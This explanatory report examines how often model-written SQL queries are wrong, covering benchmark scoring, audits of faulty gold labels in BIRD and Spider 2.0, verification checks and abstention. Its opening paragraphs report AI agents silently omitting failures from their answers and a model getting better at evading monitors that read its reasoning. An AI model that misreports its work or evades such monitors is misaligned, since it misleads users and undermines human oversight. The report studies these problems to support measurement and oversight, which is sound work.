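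The newer models are more capable but did worse on this point, which complicates the hope that agents will become trustworthy as models improve. Instructions helped, so companies that build their own agents can reduce the problem if they think to add them.

Reading the model's reasoning to catch omissions may not work for long either. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights OpenAI's finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters most.

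The surrounding software can keep a record that doesn't depend on what the agent reports. If a file fails to load, the software can log the failure and print it under the answer without interpreting the question. But if the agent detected a gap in the folder and never tried to open the missing file, the software would miss the problem unless someone had configured it to check for one stock sheet per week.

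## How often model-written queries are wrong

Most published estimates of how often model-written queries are wrong come from benchmarks, which are public sets of questions with reference answers. The leading systems now score between 80% and 90% on the two best-known benchmarks, so roughly 10% to 20% of their answers appear to be wrong. But people wrote the reference answers, and recent audits found faults in a third to nearly two-thirds of them.

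### How a benchmark scores a query

To make a benchmark example, an annotator takes a database, writes a question about it, and writes the SQL that answers the question, called the gold query. Some benchmarks add a hint if the question needs outside knowledge. The home page of the BIRD benchmark, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, gives the example of a question about loans with the hint that only accounts of the type "OWNER" qualify.

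The system under test reads the question, the hint and a description of the tables, and writes its own query. Scoring software runs both queries on the same database and compares the results. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which they match:

EX = (number of questions with matching results) / (number of questions)

Comparing results is fairer than comparing the SQL text, since two correct queries can look very different. But researchers don't agree on what counts as a match (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026, *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*). A request for a list of customers could reasonably return names, ID numbers or both, but most scoring programs accept only the version in the gold query.

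Other rules are too lenient. BIRD compares the two results as sets, which ignores repeated rows. In the shop, a query for customers who have ordered something might use the table that joins orders to items and list Ana three times and Ben once. BIRD's rule treats this as equal to a list with each name once, but a manager who counted the rows would get four customers instead of two.

### Wrong queries that match by luck

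A wrong query can also match the gold query's result because the test data don't reveal its mistake. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao et al., 2026) gives an example in which the task is to count the schools in a county. The gold query counts entries in the `School` column, which holds names, and the model's query counts entries in a column of ID numbers. SQL's `COUNT` skips empty entries, so if the county has three schools and one has no name on record, the gold query returns 2 and the model's returns 3. If every school has a name, both return 3 and the model's query is marked correct.

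Two queries are equivalent only if they return the same results on every database that the table definitions allow, and nobody can test them all. Chen and colleagues' software analyzes the queries to find situations that could make their results differ, such as missing names or duplicate rows, and generates small databases that contain those situations. If the queries return different results on one of these databases, a person can inspect it to see why.

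A reader might well side with the model in this example, because a school with no recorded name is still a school. Software that compares a query with a gold query can't determine which one is right when they differ.

### From Spider to Spider 2.0

Spider, released in 2018 by researchers at Yale, set the pattern for current benchmarks. It covers 200 databases and includes queries that join several tables, while a widely used earlier benchmark had only single-table questions. By 2024, GPT-4o could solve 86.6% of Spider's questions.

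BIRD followed in 2023 with 12,751 questions on 95 databases, many of them with the inconsistent entries of real records. Scores on its hidden test set started low and rose steadily:

| Date | System | BIRD score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT | 39.3% |
| July 2023 | GPT-4 | 54.9% |
| July 2024 | Distillery with GPT-4o | 71.8% |
| November 2025 | Google's best single model | 76.1% |
| June 2026 | Google's Gemini-SQL2 | 80.0% |
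| August 2026 | Leader of the standings | 82% |

The November 2025 figure is from *A new top score* (Pourreza and Kubik, 2025). The June figure is from The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, which reports about 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and about 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Spider 2.0 came out in 2024 and was much harder. According to XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* paper, the benchmark's 632 problems come from real business databases, which often have more than 1,000 columns, and the problems often need over 100 lines of SQL to solve. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the strongest models of the time, solved 17.1%, and GPT-4o solved 10.1%.

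Scores on the most popular version, Spider 2.0-Snow, which has 547 questions on Snowflake databases, then rose quickly. In May 2026, a system called Native mini led with 90.31%, ahead of entries from AT&T with RelationalAI (86.28%) and ByteDance (84.10%). The software around the model accounts for some of the improvement. With o1-preview, XLANG Lab's basic agent scored 23.58% and a more elaborate agent, ReFoRCE, scored 31.26%. The choice of benchmark matters even more. CHESS with GPT-4o scored about 67% on BIRD but 1.28% on Spider 2.0-Snow.

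The most recent results for frontier models are from *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, August 2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, both of which now have successors, scored in the mid-80s on a part of BIRD. Experts had corrected the gold queries in that part, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table above.

### The University of Illinois audit

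In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin et al. (2026) audited the reference SQL for 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset that BIRD's team had released in 2024 as high-quality examples, and for the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions whose reference SQL was public.

In the first of the audit's three stages, an AI agent using OpenAI's o3 model examined each example. It ran small queries against the database to test one aspect of the gold query at a time, for up to 30 rounds, and then wrote a report on any faults.

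In the second stage, two of the researchers separately checked every example the agent had flagged, and all four discussed the cases where the two disagreed. On BIRD, they confirmed only 228 of the 274 flagged examples. In the third stage, the researchers looked for the same kinds of fault in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also added errors that SQL experts at the company Arcwise had found earlier.

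They found faults in 263 of the 498 BIRD examples (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples (62.8%). An earlier version of the paper, by Jin, Choi and colleagues, had put the second figure at 66.1%. The faults fall into four types, and one example can have several:

| Type of fault | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SQL doesn't match the question's wording | swaps latitude and longitude | 77 | 37 |
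| The SQL misreads the tables or data | leaves in duplicate rows after a join | 152 | 44 |
| The outside knowledge is wrong | treats "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, leaving out kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | asks for a "doctor's diagnosis" that two tables record | 78 | 18 |
| Examples with at least one fault | | 263 | 76 |

The swapped coordinates come from a question about the daily weather in July 2019 within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a spot in the Persian Gulf. Snowflake's function for making a point takes the longitude first, but the annotators wrote the latitude first, so their query looks up weather in north-western Ukraine. The benchmark therefore marks a model's correct query as wrong.

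Some gold queries contain the same mistakes that models make. In four Spider 2.0-Snow examples, the gold query stops at the start of the last day, just as the shop's query for March sales left out nearly all of 31 March. In another four, a join multiplies rows, as in the query that turned the shop's $150 into $350. On these examples, a model gets the point only if it makes the same mistake as the annotators.

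The auditors used a strict standard. They counted ambiguous questions as faulty, even though a system might guess the intended reading, and they counted a gold query with faulty logic even if it happened to return the right result. But people didn't review every example the agent had passed, so the audit may have missed some faults.

### Re-scoring 16 systems

To find out whether the faults affect scores, Jin and Zhu drew 100 questions at random from the 1,534 in BIRD's development set, the part that researchers can download. They had to correct 48, changing the SQL in 41, the question in 19 and the hint in 17. Some needed more than one change.

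One question asked which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and the gold query sorted them as text, which ranks an 11-minute lap as faster than a two-minute one. The question was also ambiguous about the year and about whether to return a name or an ID. The researchers rewrote the question and converted the times to numbers. They also added an invented driver with an 11-minute lap, because both ways of sorting gave the same result on the existing data.

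They made additions like this for six questions. The additions had little effect on the rankings, which suggests that luck on the test data distorted the comparison between systems much less than the faulty labels did.

The researchers then ran 16 publicly available systems on both versions of the 100 questions. Twelve improved. CHESS gained most, going from 62% to 81%, and SFT CodeS-15B lost most, falling from 56% to 52%. The ranks moved by five places on average and by nine at most:

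| System | Rank on original labels | Rank on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

With only 100 questions, a score of 81% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so closely matched systems would change places on any new sample. But the ranking on the original 100 questions correlated well (0.85) with the ranking on the full development set. The correlation between the rankings before and after the corrections was only 0.32, so the corrections probably caused most of the movement.

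It is less clear what the new ranking measures. Thirteen of SFT CodeS-15B's answers counted as right before the corrections and wrong afterwards. For ten of them, the researchers had changed the question or hint as well as the SQL, so the system was answering a different question. The researchers also revised each example for up to three rounds until they agreed with their AI reviewer, so the corrected answers may favour interpretations that language models tend to produce.

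### Other audits

The Illinois figure for BIRD is near the top of a wide range. Liu and colleagues, who built the NL2SQL-Bugs collection, found errors in about 7% of BIRD's examples, while the group that built the auditing tool SQLDriller found them in 50.1%. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, attribute the spread to differences in method and in what counts as an error.

Two doctoral students independently judged the gold queries for 200 questions drawn at random from BIRD's development set, and two professors settled the disagreements. They found 68 errors (34%), most of them in the SQL. For example, one question asked for all accounts that met a condition, but the gold query returned only the first.

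BIRD's team corrected every label error it had found in the development set in September 2023, and GPT-3.5's score rose from 37.22% to 42.24% with no change to the model. The team released another update in November 2025, after a review by five doctoral students and industry engineers. Zhou and colleagues found that 47 of the 68 errors they had identified were still there. They estimate that about 37% of the labels in the updated set are wrong, plus or minus six or seven points, compared with 27% in the original Spider.

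Spider 2.0's gold queries have also changed. The Illinois researchers audited the August 2025 version, and XLANG Lab updated the queries on 29 October 2025. (Its news page dates the update to 2024, but lists it above several entries from 2025.) The 62.8% therefore doesn't describe the labels behind the May 2026 standings. The update may have fixed most of the faults, though what happened with BIRD is a reason for caution. Before the audit, XLANG Lab had already checked the examples twice, correcting 45% in the first round and 5% in the second.

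### What a score of 90% can mean

If 62.8% of the labels were still faulty, only 37.2% would be sound, so a system that scored 90.31% would have matched a faulty label on at least 53 of every 100 questions. A system could match a faulty label because the fault doesn't affect the result on the test data, or because the system resolves an ambiguous question the same way as the annotator or makes the same mistake.

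Developers can also adapt their systems to the benchmark. XLANG Lab released all the questions with their reference results in December 2024 so that people could score their own systems. For seven of the audited questions, an answer counts as correct only if the system has removed the quotation marks from the output, although the question doesn't ask for this. A team could learn to remove them by studying the reference results, which would raise its score without making its system better at answering a manager's question.

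Faulty labels can make a system's score on BIRD differ widely from its true accuracy. Suppose a system scores 82% on questions of which 37% have faulty labels, and assume that any answer that matches a faulty label is wrong. In the best case, out of every 100 questions, the system is right on all 63 with sound labels, matches 19 faulty labels, and is right on the other 18, for a true accuracy of 81%. In the worst case, it matches all 37 faulty labels and only 45 sound ones, for a true accuracy of 45%. Some faulty label queries still return the right result, so true accuracy could also exceed 81%.

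Results from the re-scored systems suggest that the worst case is unlikely. For the average system, the corrections changed 16.4 of every 100 answers from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, a net gain of about eight points. Most of these systems were therefore somewhat more accurate than their original scores indicated. Google researchers also found that faulty labels caused over two-thirds of a query generator's apparent failures (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026, *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*).

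The eight answers that changed from correct to incorrect matter more for silent errors because, if the corrections are sound, the benchmark had counted wrong or doubtful answers as successes. The two systems that tied for first on the corrected questions still got 19 of the 100 wrong.

Small differences in score between systems mean little. Correcting one label can move the gap between two systems by at most two questions, when one system gains the point and the other loses it. Zhou and colleagues assume that each of the 564 faulty labels moves the gap by that much in a random direction. The standard deviation is then 2 × √564, or about 47 of the 1,534 questions, which is 3.1 percentage points. For 95% confidence that one system is better, the gap must be at least 1.645 times that, or 5.09 points. The top system on BIRD's development set doesn't lead any of the next 20 by that much. The true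 threshold is probably lower, because similar systems tend to gain and lose the same questions, but a company choosing between products that score 82% and 80% should still ignore the difference.

### Private company data

Benchmarks use public databases and questions from annotators, while a company's tables have names that only its staff understand and its questions come from people who need an answer. BEAVER, a benchmark from 2024, tries to match company conditions more closely. In *BADGER*, Serrao, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first enterprise benchmark to use real private data warehouses and the queries that employees had run on them. They also write that people who deploy text-to-SQL in companies report a persistent gap between benchmark scores and reliability in practice.

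Serrao and colleagues work at Merkle, a company that builds such systems for clients in finance, retail and healthcare. They had three experts independently judge each of 150 queries from live client projects. All three agreed on 82% of the queries. Because experts disagree on the rest, the error rate depends partly on who judges the queries, which limits how precisely anyone can measure accuracy.

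They then measured how well automatic scoring methods agreed with the experts' verdicts, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Six existing methods scored between about 0.2 and 0.4. Disagreements commonly arose because a query named a column or rounded a number differently from the gold query. Merkle's own method, which has a model match up the columns and then compares the values by fixed rules, scored 0.717. Outsiders can't check the comparison because Merkle can't publish its clients' queries, but it suggests that standard scoring scripts may be unreliable on company data.

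### Large tables and the cost of a wrong query

A wrong query costs almost nothing to run on a small database, but on a table with billions of rows, the company pays for the computing time as well as getting a wrong answer. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?* (Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas, 2026) proposes measures that include this cost, under the name Text-to-Big SQL.

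They distinguish wrong answers by what it takes to repair them. If the result has an extra column, the user can delete it. If a column is missing, someone has to run the query again, but at least the gap is visible. If the result has the wrong number of rows, because of a faulty filter or join, the user may never notice. The researchers call these silent failures. Their main cost measure is the expected cost of a valid query:

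CVQ = C / p

where C is the cost of one attempt, including the model fees and the computing time, and p is the share of attempts that give a valid result. If an attempt costs $0.01 and half the attempts work, a valid result costs $0.02 on average.

They tested ten models on eight BIRD questions. Here are four of them:

| Model | Share of results that match the gold query | Average time | Cost per valid query |
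|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 8.4 s | $0.0044 |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 6.6 s | $0.0107 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 8.4 s | $0.0124 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 12.6 s | $0.0359 |

These percentages aren't general error rates, because the researchers chose questions that nearly all the models could answer. They did this to compare speed and cost among models of similar accuracy, and the costs differ by a factor of eight.

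The formula assumes that the user retries until the result is valid, so it works for failures she can see. After a silent error she has no reason to retry, so she pays for one attempt and gets a wrong figure, and the harm depends on how she uses it. A model with cheap but less accurate queries can therefore look better on this measure than it would in use.

Large tables also make some of the usual remedies expensive. Running several draft queries and comparing their results costs little beyond the model fees on BIRD, whose databases average about a third of a gigabyte, but on a large data warehouse every draft scans the data again. For this reason, Eizaguirre and colleagues stopped their agent after its first full query.

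### How well people do

An error rate of 10% or 20% should be compared with that of the people who would otherwise write the queries. On BIRD, data engineers and database students who had the same hints as the systems scored 92.96%, so about 7% of their answers were wrong by the benchmark's count.

The human score is surprisingly high if a third or more of the labels are wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that about 37% of the labels they audited were wrong. If the hidden test questions are similar, people must have matched the wrong label on at least 30 of every 100 questions. They probably misread questions in the same ways as the annotators, and they had the same faulty hints. For example, someone whose hint equates K-12 with grades 1 to 12 will use the K-12 column, as the annotator did. The human score therefore measures how often trained people with the same hints agree, and it may overstate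 how often they are right.

Zhu and colleagues, who include the four Illinois auditors, report a model that exceeds this mark. They found that 52.1% of the gold queries in a large sample of BIRD's training questions were wrong, and they corrected the sample. They then trained an open model on the cleaned data by rewarding it for queries that return the right result. For each question, the model drafts 16 queries and picks one from the largest group that return the same result, which costs $0.56. The model was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, at 12% to 15% of their cost.

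This is strong evidence that much of the remaining error came from faulty training data. It doesn't quite show that the model outperforms people, because the model was scored on corrected labels and people were scored on uncorrected ones. People might score higher on corrected labels, since they would no longer be marked down for disagreeing with a wrong answer.

### Measuring one organisation's error rate

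A company's error rate depends on its tables, its staff and what they ask, so it can't get that rate from any of these scores. It can measure the rate directly, and the Merkle and SALUS studies show most of what it needs to do that.

The questions should be a random sample of those employees actually asked in, say, the last three months. Questions chosen for their importance or made up for the test would probably be easier or harder than the real mix. Asking many different questions matters more than repeating a few. dbt Labs' test was weak in this respect because it used only 11 insurance questions.

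Two analysts should then work out each answer independently on the company's live data before they see the model's query. If they disagree, they should ask the person who posed the question, because only that person knows what it meant. Some questions will turn out to be ambiguous, and the company should count those separately.

Each of the model's answers is then right, a loud failure or a silent error. Suppose that out of 200 questions, the model answers 150 correctly, returns an error message or refuses on 20, and gives a normal-looking wrong answer on 30. The rate that concerns the manager is the share of delivered answers that are wrong:

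30 / (150 + 30) = 16.7%

With a sample this size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 22%. The analysts would need to check about 1,300 delivered answers to estimate it to within two percentage points.

Software can extend the analysts' work to answers that they haven't checked. Suppose an automatic checker flags 25% of all the answers that a company's tool delivers in a month. The analysts' sample shows that it flags 80% of the wrong answers and also 10% of the right ones. The formula that Zhou and colleagues used for BIRD's labels then gives the true error rate:

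(0.25 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 21.4%

This corrects for the checker's mistakes, but it doesn't greatly reduce the need for analysts. For the older version of BIRD, Zhou and colleagues ran their checker on all 1,534 questions and got a range of 33% to 45%. The 200 human-labelled questions alone give an only slightly wider range, about 27% to 41%, because uncertainty about the checker's own error rates cancels most of the benefit of the extra questions.

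The checker is more useful for noticing changes. If the share of flagged answers jumps after the company switches models or reorganises its tables, the analysts know to draw a new sample. They would also have to measure the checker again, because it may miss more errors from the new model than from the old one.

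## Whether a wrong query can be caught before its answer is used

A company that samples its answers in this way might learn that one in six is wrong, but not which ones. To protect the manager, software has to judge each query before she sees the result. It has no right answer to compare with, because if the company already had a gold query for her question, it would run that instead.

A verifier judges whether a query correctly answers a question, using the question, the table descriptions and the query. It has to compare the query with the question, whereas the checks inside an agent's run, such as RADAR's, compare each step with the data. Running the query doesn't help much. Richardson found in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) that whether a query ran and returned rows predicted its correctness no better than chance.

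Take the manager's question about sales in March 2026 and the faulty query from earlier:

```sql
SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders
WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31';
```

The query returns $9,000 instead of $9,300 because `order_date` includes the time of day, so the query leaves out orders placed after midnight at the start of 31 March.

### Four checks on the March query

The easiest check is to show a model the question, the tables and the query and ask whether the query is right. This might reveal, for example, that `order_date` holds times. The model that wrote the query should not be the one to judge it, though. Richardson had GPT-4o mini review and revise its queries and state its confidence. It reported at least 90% confidence in 99% of them, but fewer than half were right. Separate judges did better. Given one right query and one wrong one, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet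 4.6 each scored the right one higher about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A round-trip check translates the query back into a question. One model, given only the query and the tables, writes the question that the query seems to answer. Another model rates from 1 to 5 how well this matches the manager's question. If the query had left out the year, the new question would cover March in every year, and the rating would be low. But a model would probably translate the faulty query as "What was the total of all orders from 1 to 31 March 2026?", which matches the manager's question, so the query would pass.

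Software can also run the query on invented data. A model that hasn't seen the query makes up a tiny database and works out the answer by reading it:

| order_date | total |
|---|---|
| 10 March 2026, 11:00 | $40 |
| 31 March 2026, 15:20 | $25 |
| 2 April 2026, 09:30 | $60 |

The March total in the invented rows is $65, but the query returns $40 on them, so the software rejects the query. Alrashed and colleagues, who developed this check for use on live questions, argue that inventing a few rows with a clear answer is much easier for a model than writing flawless SQL. They also tried having the model pick an answer first and then build rows that produce it. Real rows would be less useful, because a random sample may contain nothing relevant to the question. Even with invented rows, the check catches this error only if the model happens to include an order late on 31 March.

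The last of the four checks compares several drafts of a query for the same question, so it accepts the $9,000 answer if most drafts make the same mistake. Richardson drew eight drafts for each of 800 BIRD questions. Agreement among drafts ranked a right query above a wrong one only 61% to 68% of the time, depending on how he measured agreement. It worked worst on simple questions, where the drafts often all gave the same wrong answer.

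### Proving that two queries agree

A stricter comparison of two attempts looks at the queries themselves and asks whether any data could make their results differ. *VeriEQL* (2024) introduced a tool that answers this for tables up to a chosen size. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, extended it and explain it with two queries that select ID numbers from a table, one keeping those above 1 and the other those above 2. Suppose the table has one row, with ID number x. The results differ if one query keeps the row and the other drops it:

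(x > 1 and x ≤ 2) or (x ≤ 1 and x > 2)

A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, finds x = 2. This gives a one-row table on which the queries return different results. If no value had worked, the tool would have proved that the queries agree on every table with at most one row.

The size limit matters because some errors appear only when a table has several rows. If every order has at least one line, the shop's $350 query, which joined orders to their lines, agrees with the correct query when each table has one row. When an order has two lines, the first query counts that order's total twice. Klopfenstein and colleagues found many more differences when they raised the limit from one row to two, and few more beyond three. No method can decide, for all of SQL and tables of every size, whether two queries always give the same answer.

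When the tool rechecked answers from ten systems that had passed on BIRD's test databases, accuracy fell by 10 to 14 points. Finding a difference between a system's query and the gold query took under four seconds on average. But an inspection of 50 differences for one system found that the system's query was at fault in only 26%, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the gold query was wrong in more than half.

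This method needs a second query for comparison, and nobody has a gold query when the system is in use. A company could still compare two drafts and show an analyst a small table on which they give different results. For the March question, that table might contain a single order at 3:20 p.m. on the 31st, and the analyst would only have to say whether it counts. Klopfenstein and colleagues' tool would probably miss this case, since it represents a date as a year, month and day, without the time. Proving that two drafts agree also doesn't show that either answers the question. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes a system that uses VeriEQL to grade a model's queries during training, when gold queries exist, and switches it off when the model is in use.

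### What Google's researchers measured

Alrashed and colleagues tested the critique, the round trip and the invented data on questions from Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA, a smaller set about databases from data-science competitions. All three checks ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model. A leading query generator wrote a query for each question, and they labelled the query right if its result matched the gold query's, as 73% did. They also ran the checks on the gold queries, which a check should accept.

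| Check | Wrong queries flagged | Right queries flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | 22.5% | 6.2% | 8 s |
| Round trip | 34.2% | 15.8% | 41 s |
| Invented data | 40.5% | 16.9% | 51 s |
| All three | 63.6% | 32.6% | about 100 s in sequence |

The figure of 64% of errors flagged in the paper's abstract comes from the last row, where the system withholds an answer if any of the three checks rejects the query. This rule also withholds nearly a third of the right answers.

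Wrong queries that passed often left out a column or used too loose a filter. Correct queries failed when they computed the answer differently than expected, or when the invented data was odd. In one test database, missing heights were recorded as −1, which distorted an average.

Suppose the manager's tool answers 1,000 questions and gets 90% right. If the checks flag 64 of the 100 errors, 36 remain silent. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the system would also withhold 90 of the 900 right answers, and the manager would see 846 answers, 4.3% of them wrong. At the measured rate of 32.6%, it withholds 293 right answers, and she sees 643 answers, 5.6% of them wrong. The checks nearly halve her risk of using a wrong number, from 10% to 5.6%, but more than four in five of the withheld answers are right.

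### False alarms that were not false

Some of those false alarms came from flaws in the benchmark. The invented-data check rejected 1,067 gold queries, and Alrashed and colleagues examined 90 of them by hand. They traced 63 of the rejections (70%) to the benchmark, usually because the gold query was wrong and sometimes because the question was ambiguous. These included 43 of the 45 cases where the check had accepted the generator's query and 20 of the 45 where it had rejected both queries.

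This is the basis for the paper's statement that over two-thirds of apparent generator failures came from flawed labels. The evidence is narrower, because the sample came from gold queries that the check had rejected, and many of the generator's failures may not be among them. The sample also drew equally from groups of very different sizes, and weighting by size lowers the 70% to 63%. The broad conclusion is still plausible, since the Illinois audit by Jin and colleagues found faults in more than half of a BIRD sample.

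After correcting for faulty labels, the researchers estimate that the invented-data check alone misses 41.2% of wrong queries and rejects only 4.2% of right ones. Here is what each set of rates would do to the 1,000 questions:

| Checks and rates | Right answers withheld | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| All three, assumed 10% false alarms | 90 | 846 | 36 (4.3%) |
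| All three, measured | 293 | 643 | 36 (5.6%) |
| Invented data, measured | 152 | 808 | 60 (7.4%) |
| Invented data, corrected | 38 | 903 | 41 (4.5%) |

The 4.2% in the last row is probably too low. If 63% of the 1,067 rejected gold queries were faulty, the check also rejected about 390 sound ones. The three benchmarks have about 3,800 gold queries in total, so it wrongly rejected about one in eight of the sound ones. At that rate, the system would withhold about 113 right answers, and about 5% of the answers it showed would be wrong.

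Under most of these assumptions, the share of wrong answers falls by about half. The main uncertainty is how many right answers a company loses in exchange. A better generator might also change these results, because its remaining errors may be subtler than those in the test.

### When withholding an answer pays

Choosing not to answer when confidence is low is called abstention. It turns a silent error into a loud failure, at the price of some unnecessary refusals. One way to weigh the two is to count a right answer as 1, a refusal as 0 and a wrong answer as −X:

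score = (right answers − X × wrong answers) / questions

Without checks, Google's generator scores 0.730 − 0.270X, where X is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. With all three checks, it answers 49.2% of questions correctly and 10.0% incorrectly, so it scores 0.492 − 0.100X. The checks therefore improve the score when X is above about 1.4. When X is above about 5, even the checked system scores below zero, and the company would do better to refuse every question.

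The penalty comes from *TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024), which also included questions that the database can't answer. When asked for the average attendance *capacity* of some shows, a system averaged the `attendance` column, which records something else, and returned 1,326.4. Half the test questions were unanswerable, and refusing one earned a point, so a system that refused everything would score 50 out of 100.

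In one test, GPT-3.5 wrote the queries and GPT-4o screened both the questions and the finished queries. Each wrong answer carried a penalty of 10. This system scored 51.4, 45.8, 46.7 and −41.5 on four datasets. A simpler system, which answered only when all five of its attempts agreed, scored between 29.8 and 45.0. On Spider, the simpler system correctly answered fewer than 5% of the answerable questions. Stronger models would do better, but the test shows that requiring unanimity can leave a tool answering few questions.

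### Stopping before the query exists

A system can also abstain earlier, while it is choosing tables and columns. In *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to detect where a model's list of tables first departs from the correct one. They use small classifiers that predict, from the model's internal activations after each token, whether it has just made an error. The model's own probabilities couldn't be used for this because they were close to 1 whether the choice was right or wrong.

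Each classifier comes with a statistical guarantee, set on examples with known answers, that it includes the true verdict at least 90% of the time. The system combines the five best by a form of majority vote. Since their errors may overlap, the combined guarantee is weaker:

Pr[the true verdict is included] ≥ 1 − 2α = 80%, with α = 0.1

On the text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD, the model chose exactly the right tables for 79.7% of questions when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, it answered 68.1% of the questions and chose the right tables for 98.9% of those. About 40% of its refusals were unnecessary. Instead of refusing, the system can ask a person questions such as whether a given table is relevant. Students who had never used SQL answered well on simple questions, but their accuracy about columns fell to 89% on the hardest ones.

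With this human help, 65% of the resulting queries were right. With perfect tables and columns, 66% were right, so about a third were wrong (by BIRD's labels) even when the system had no tables or columns left to ask about. The March query, for example, uses the right table and columns but the wrong date range. The method also needs access to a model's internal activity, which companies that rent a model from a provider usually don't have.

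### A guarantee of 10% that was really 20%

Some systems come with a guarantee that limits wrong answers across the whole process. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* examined a simple one on 508 questions. The system drafts 50 queries per question, groups those that return the same result, and answers only if the largest group is big enough. It uses labeled questions to set the required size, so that on average at most 10% of all questions should receive a wrong answer.

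The labels came from comparing results on a single database, which lets some wrong queries match by luck. When two SQL experts judged the answers of two models without seeing those labels, they found wrong answers to 20.0% and 17.2% of questions. Testing each query on many databases was stricter, but it rejected many answers that the experts accepted, and the experts judged 15% to 18% of the answers that passed to be wrong. A company that wants a guarantee of this kind would need its own analysts to label the questions that set the threshold.

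### Whether a second model repeats the first one's mistake

A model that checks a query may repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote it, because both learned from much the same text. Studies outside databases support this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, against 90.5% for the best single model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so the problem may grow as models improve.

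The evidence for SQL is more encouraging. Richardson found that the scores GPT-4o and Claude gave to the same queries had a correlation of only 0.43. The combined scores ranked a correct query above an incorrect one 82% of the time, more often than either model's scores alone. This was still not reliable enough to trust the answers. When a score built from all his signals was used to choose which questions to answer, with a 30% error rate allowed, the system answered 27% of them, and 24% of those answers were wrong. The query generator was weak and got only 45% of questions right.

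Alrashed and colleagues reply to the objection by using a fresh copy of a model as the verifier, without the generator's reasoning. They argue that this keeps the reasoning from biasing the verifier toward accepting the query. They also report that the round trip and the invented data raise false alarms almost independently.

For silent errors, it matters more whether the checks miss the same wrong queries, which can be tested with the published rates. The round-trip check accepts 65.8% of wrong queries and the invented-data check accepts 59.5%. If their misses were unrelated, both would accept 0.658 × 0.595 = 39.2% of wrong queries, close to the measured 40.2%. The critique and the round-trip check overlap much more. Both accept 60.3% of wrong queries, compared with the 51.0% expected if their misses were unrelated.

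The critique and the round trip both rely on a model reading the query, whereas the invented-data check has the engine execute it. The objection is therefore strong against a panel of models that all read the same SQL, but much weaker against a different kind of check, even one that uses the same model.

Faulty labels also make models look more alike than they are. Klopfenstein and colleagues found 36 questions on which all ten systems matched the gold query's result on the test database but differed from it on other data. On inspection, the gold query was wrong in 31, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in two.

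### Questions with more than one right answer

All these checks assume the question has one meaning. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, give the example of "the average rental price per day" for a set of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another $6 for six days. Averaging the daily prices gives ($3 + $1) / 2 = $2.00. Dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $6 / 4 = $1.50. Each query is correct under one reading of the question, so checking for wrong SQL gives no reason to reject either.

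Xu and colleagues built 204 sets of three requests that differ only in one such choice: one request asks for the first reading, one asks for the second, and one leaves the choice open. They tested two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5) and two versions of GPT-6 (Sol and Luna), and told the models to state their assumptions and include any other reading. The models answered 80% to 98% of the specific requests correctly. But in cases where a model could compute both readings, it returned both for the open request only 15% (GPT-6 Luna) to 58% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) of the time. Many answers didn't mention that there was a choice.

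One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a certain bank. Counting transactions gives 2,260 and counting accounts gives 55. Most people would want 55, but the gold query returns 2,260. About one in ten of BIRD's development questions has an unstated choice that changes the answer.

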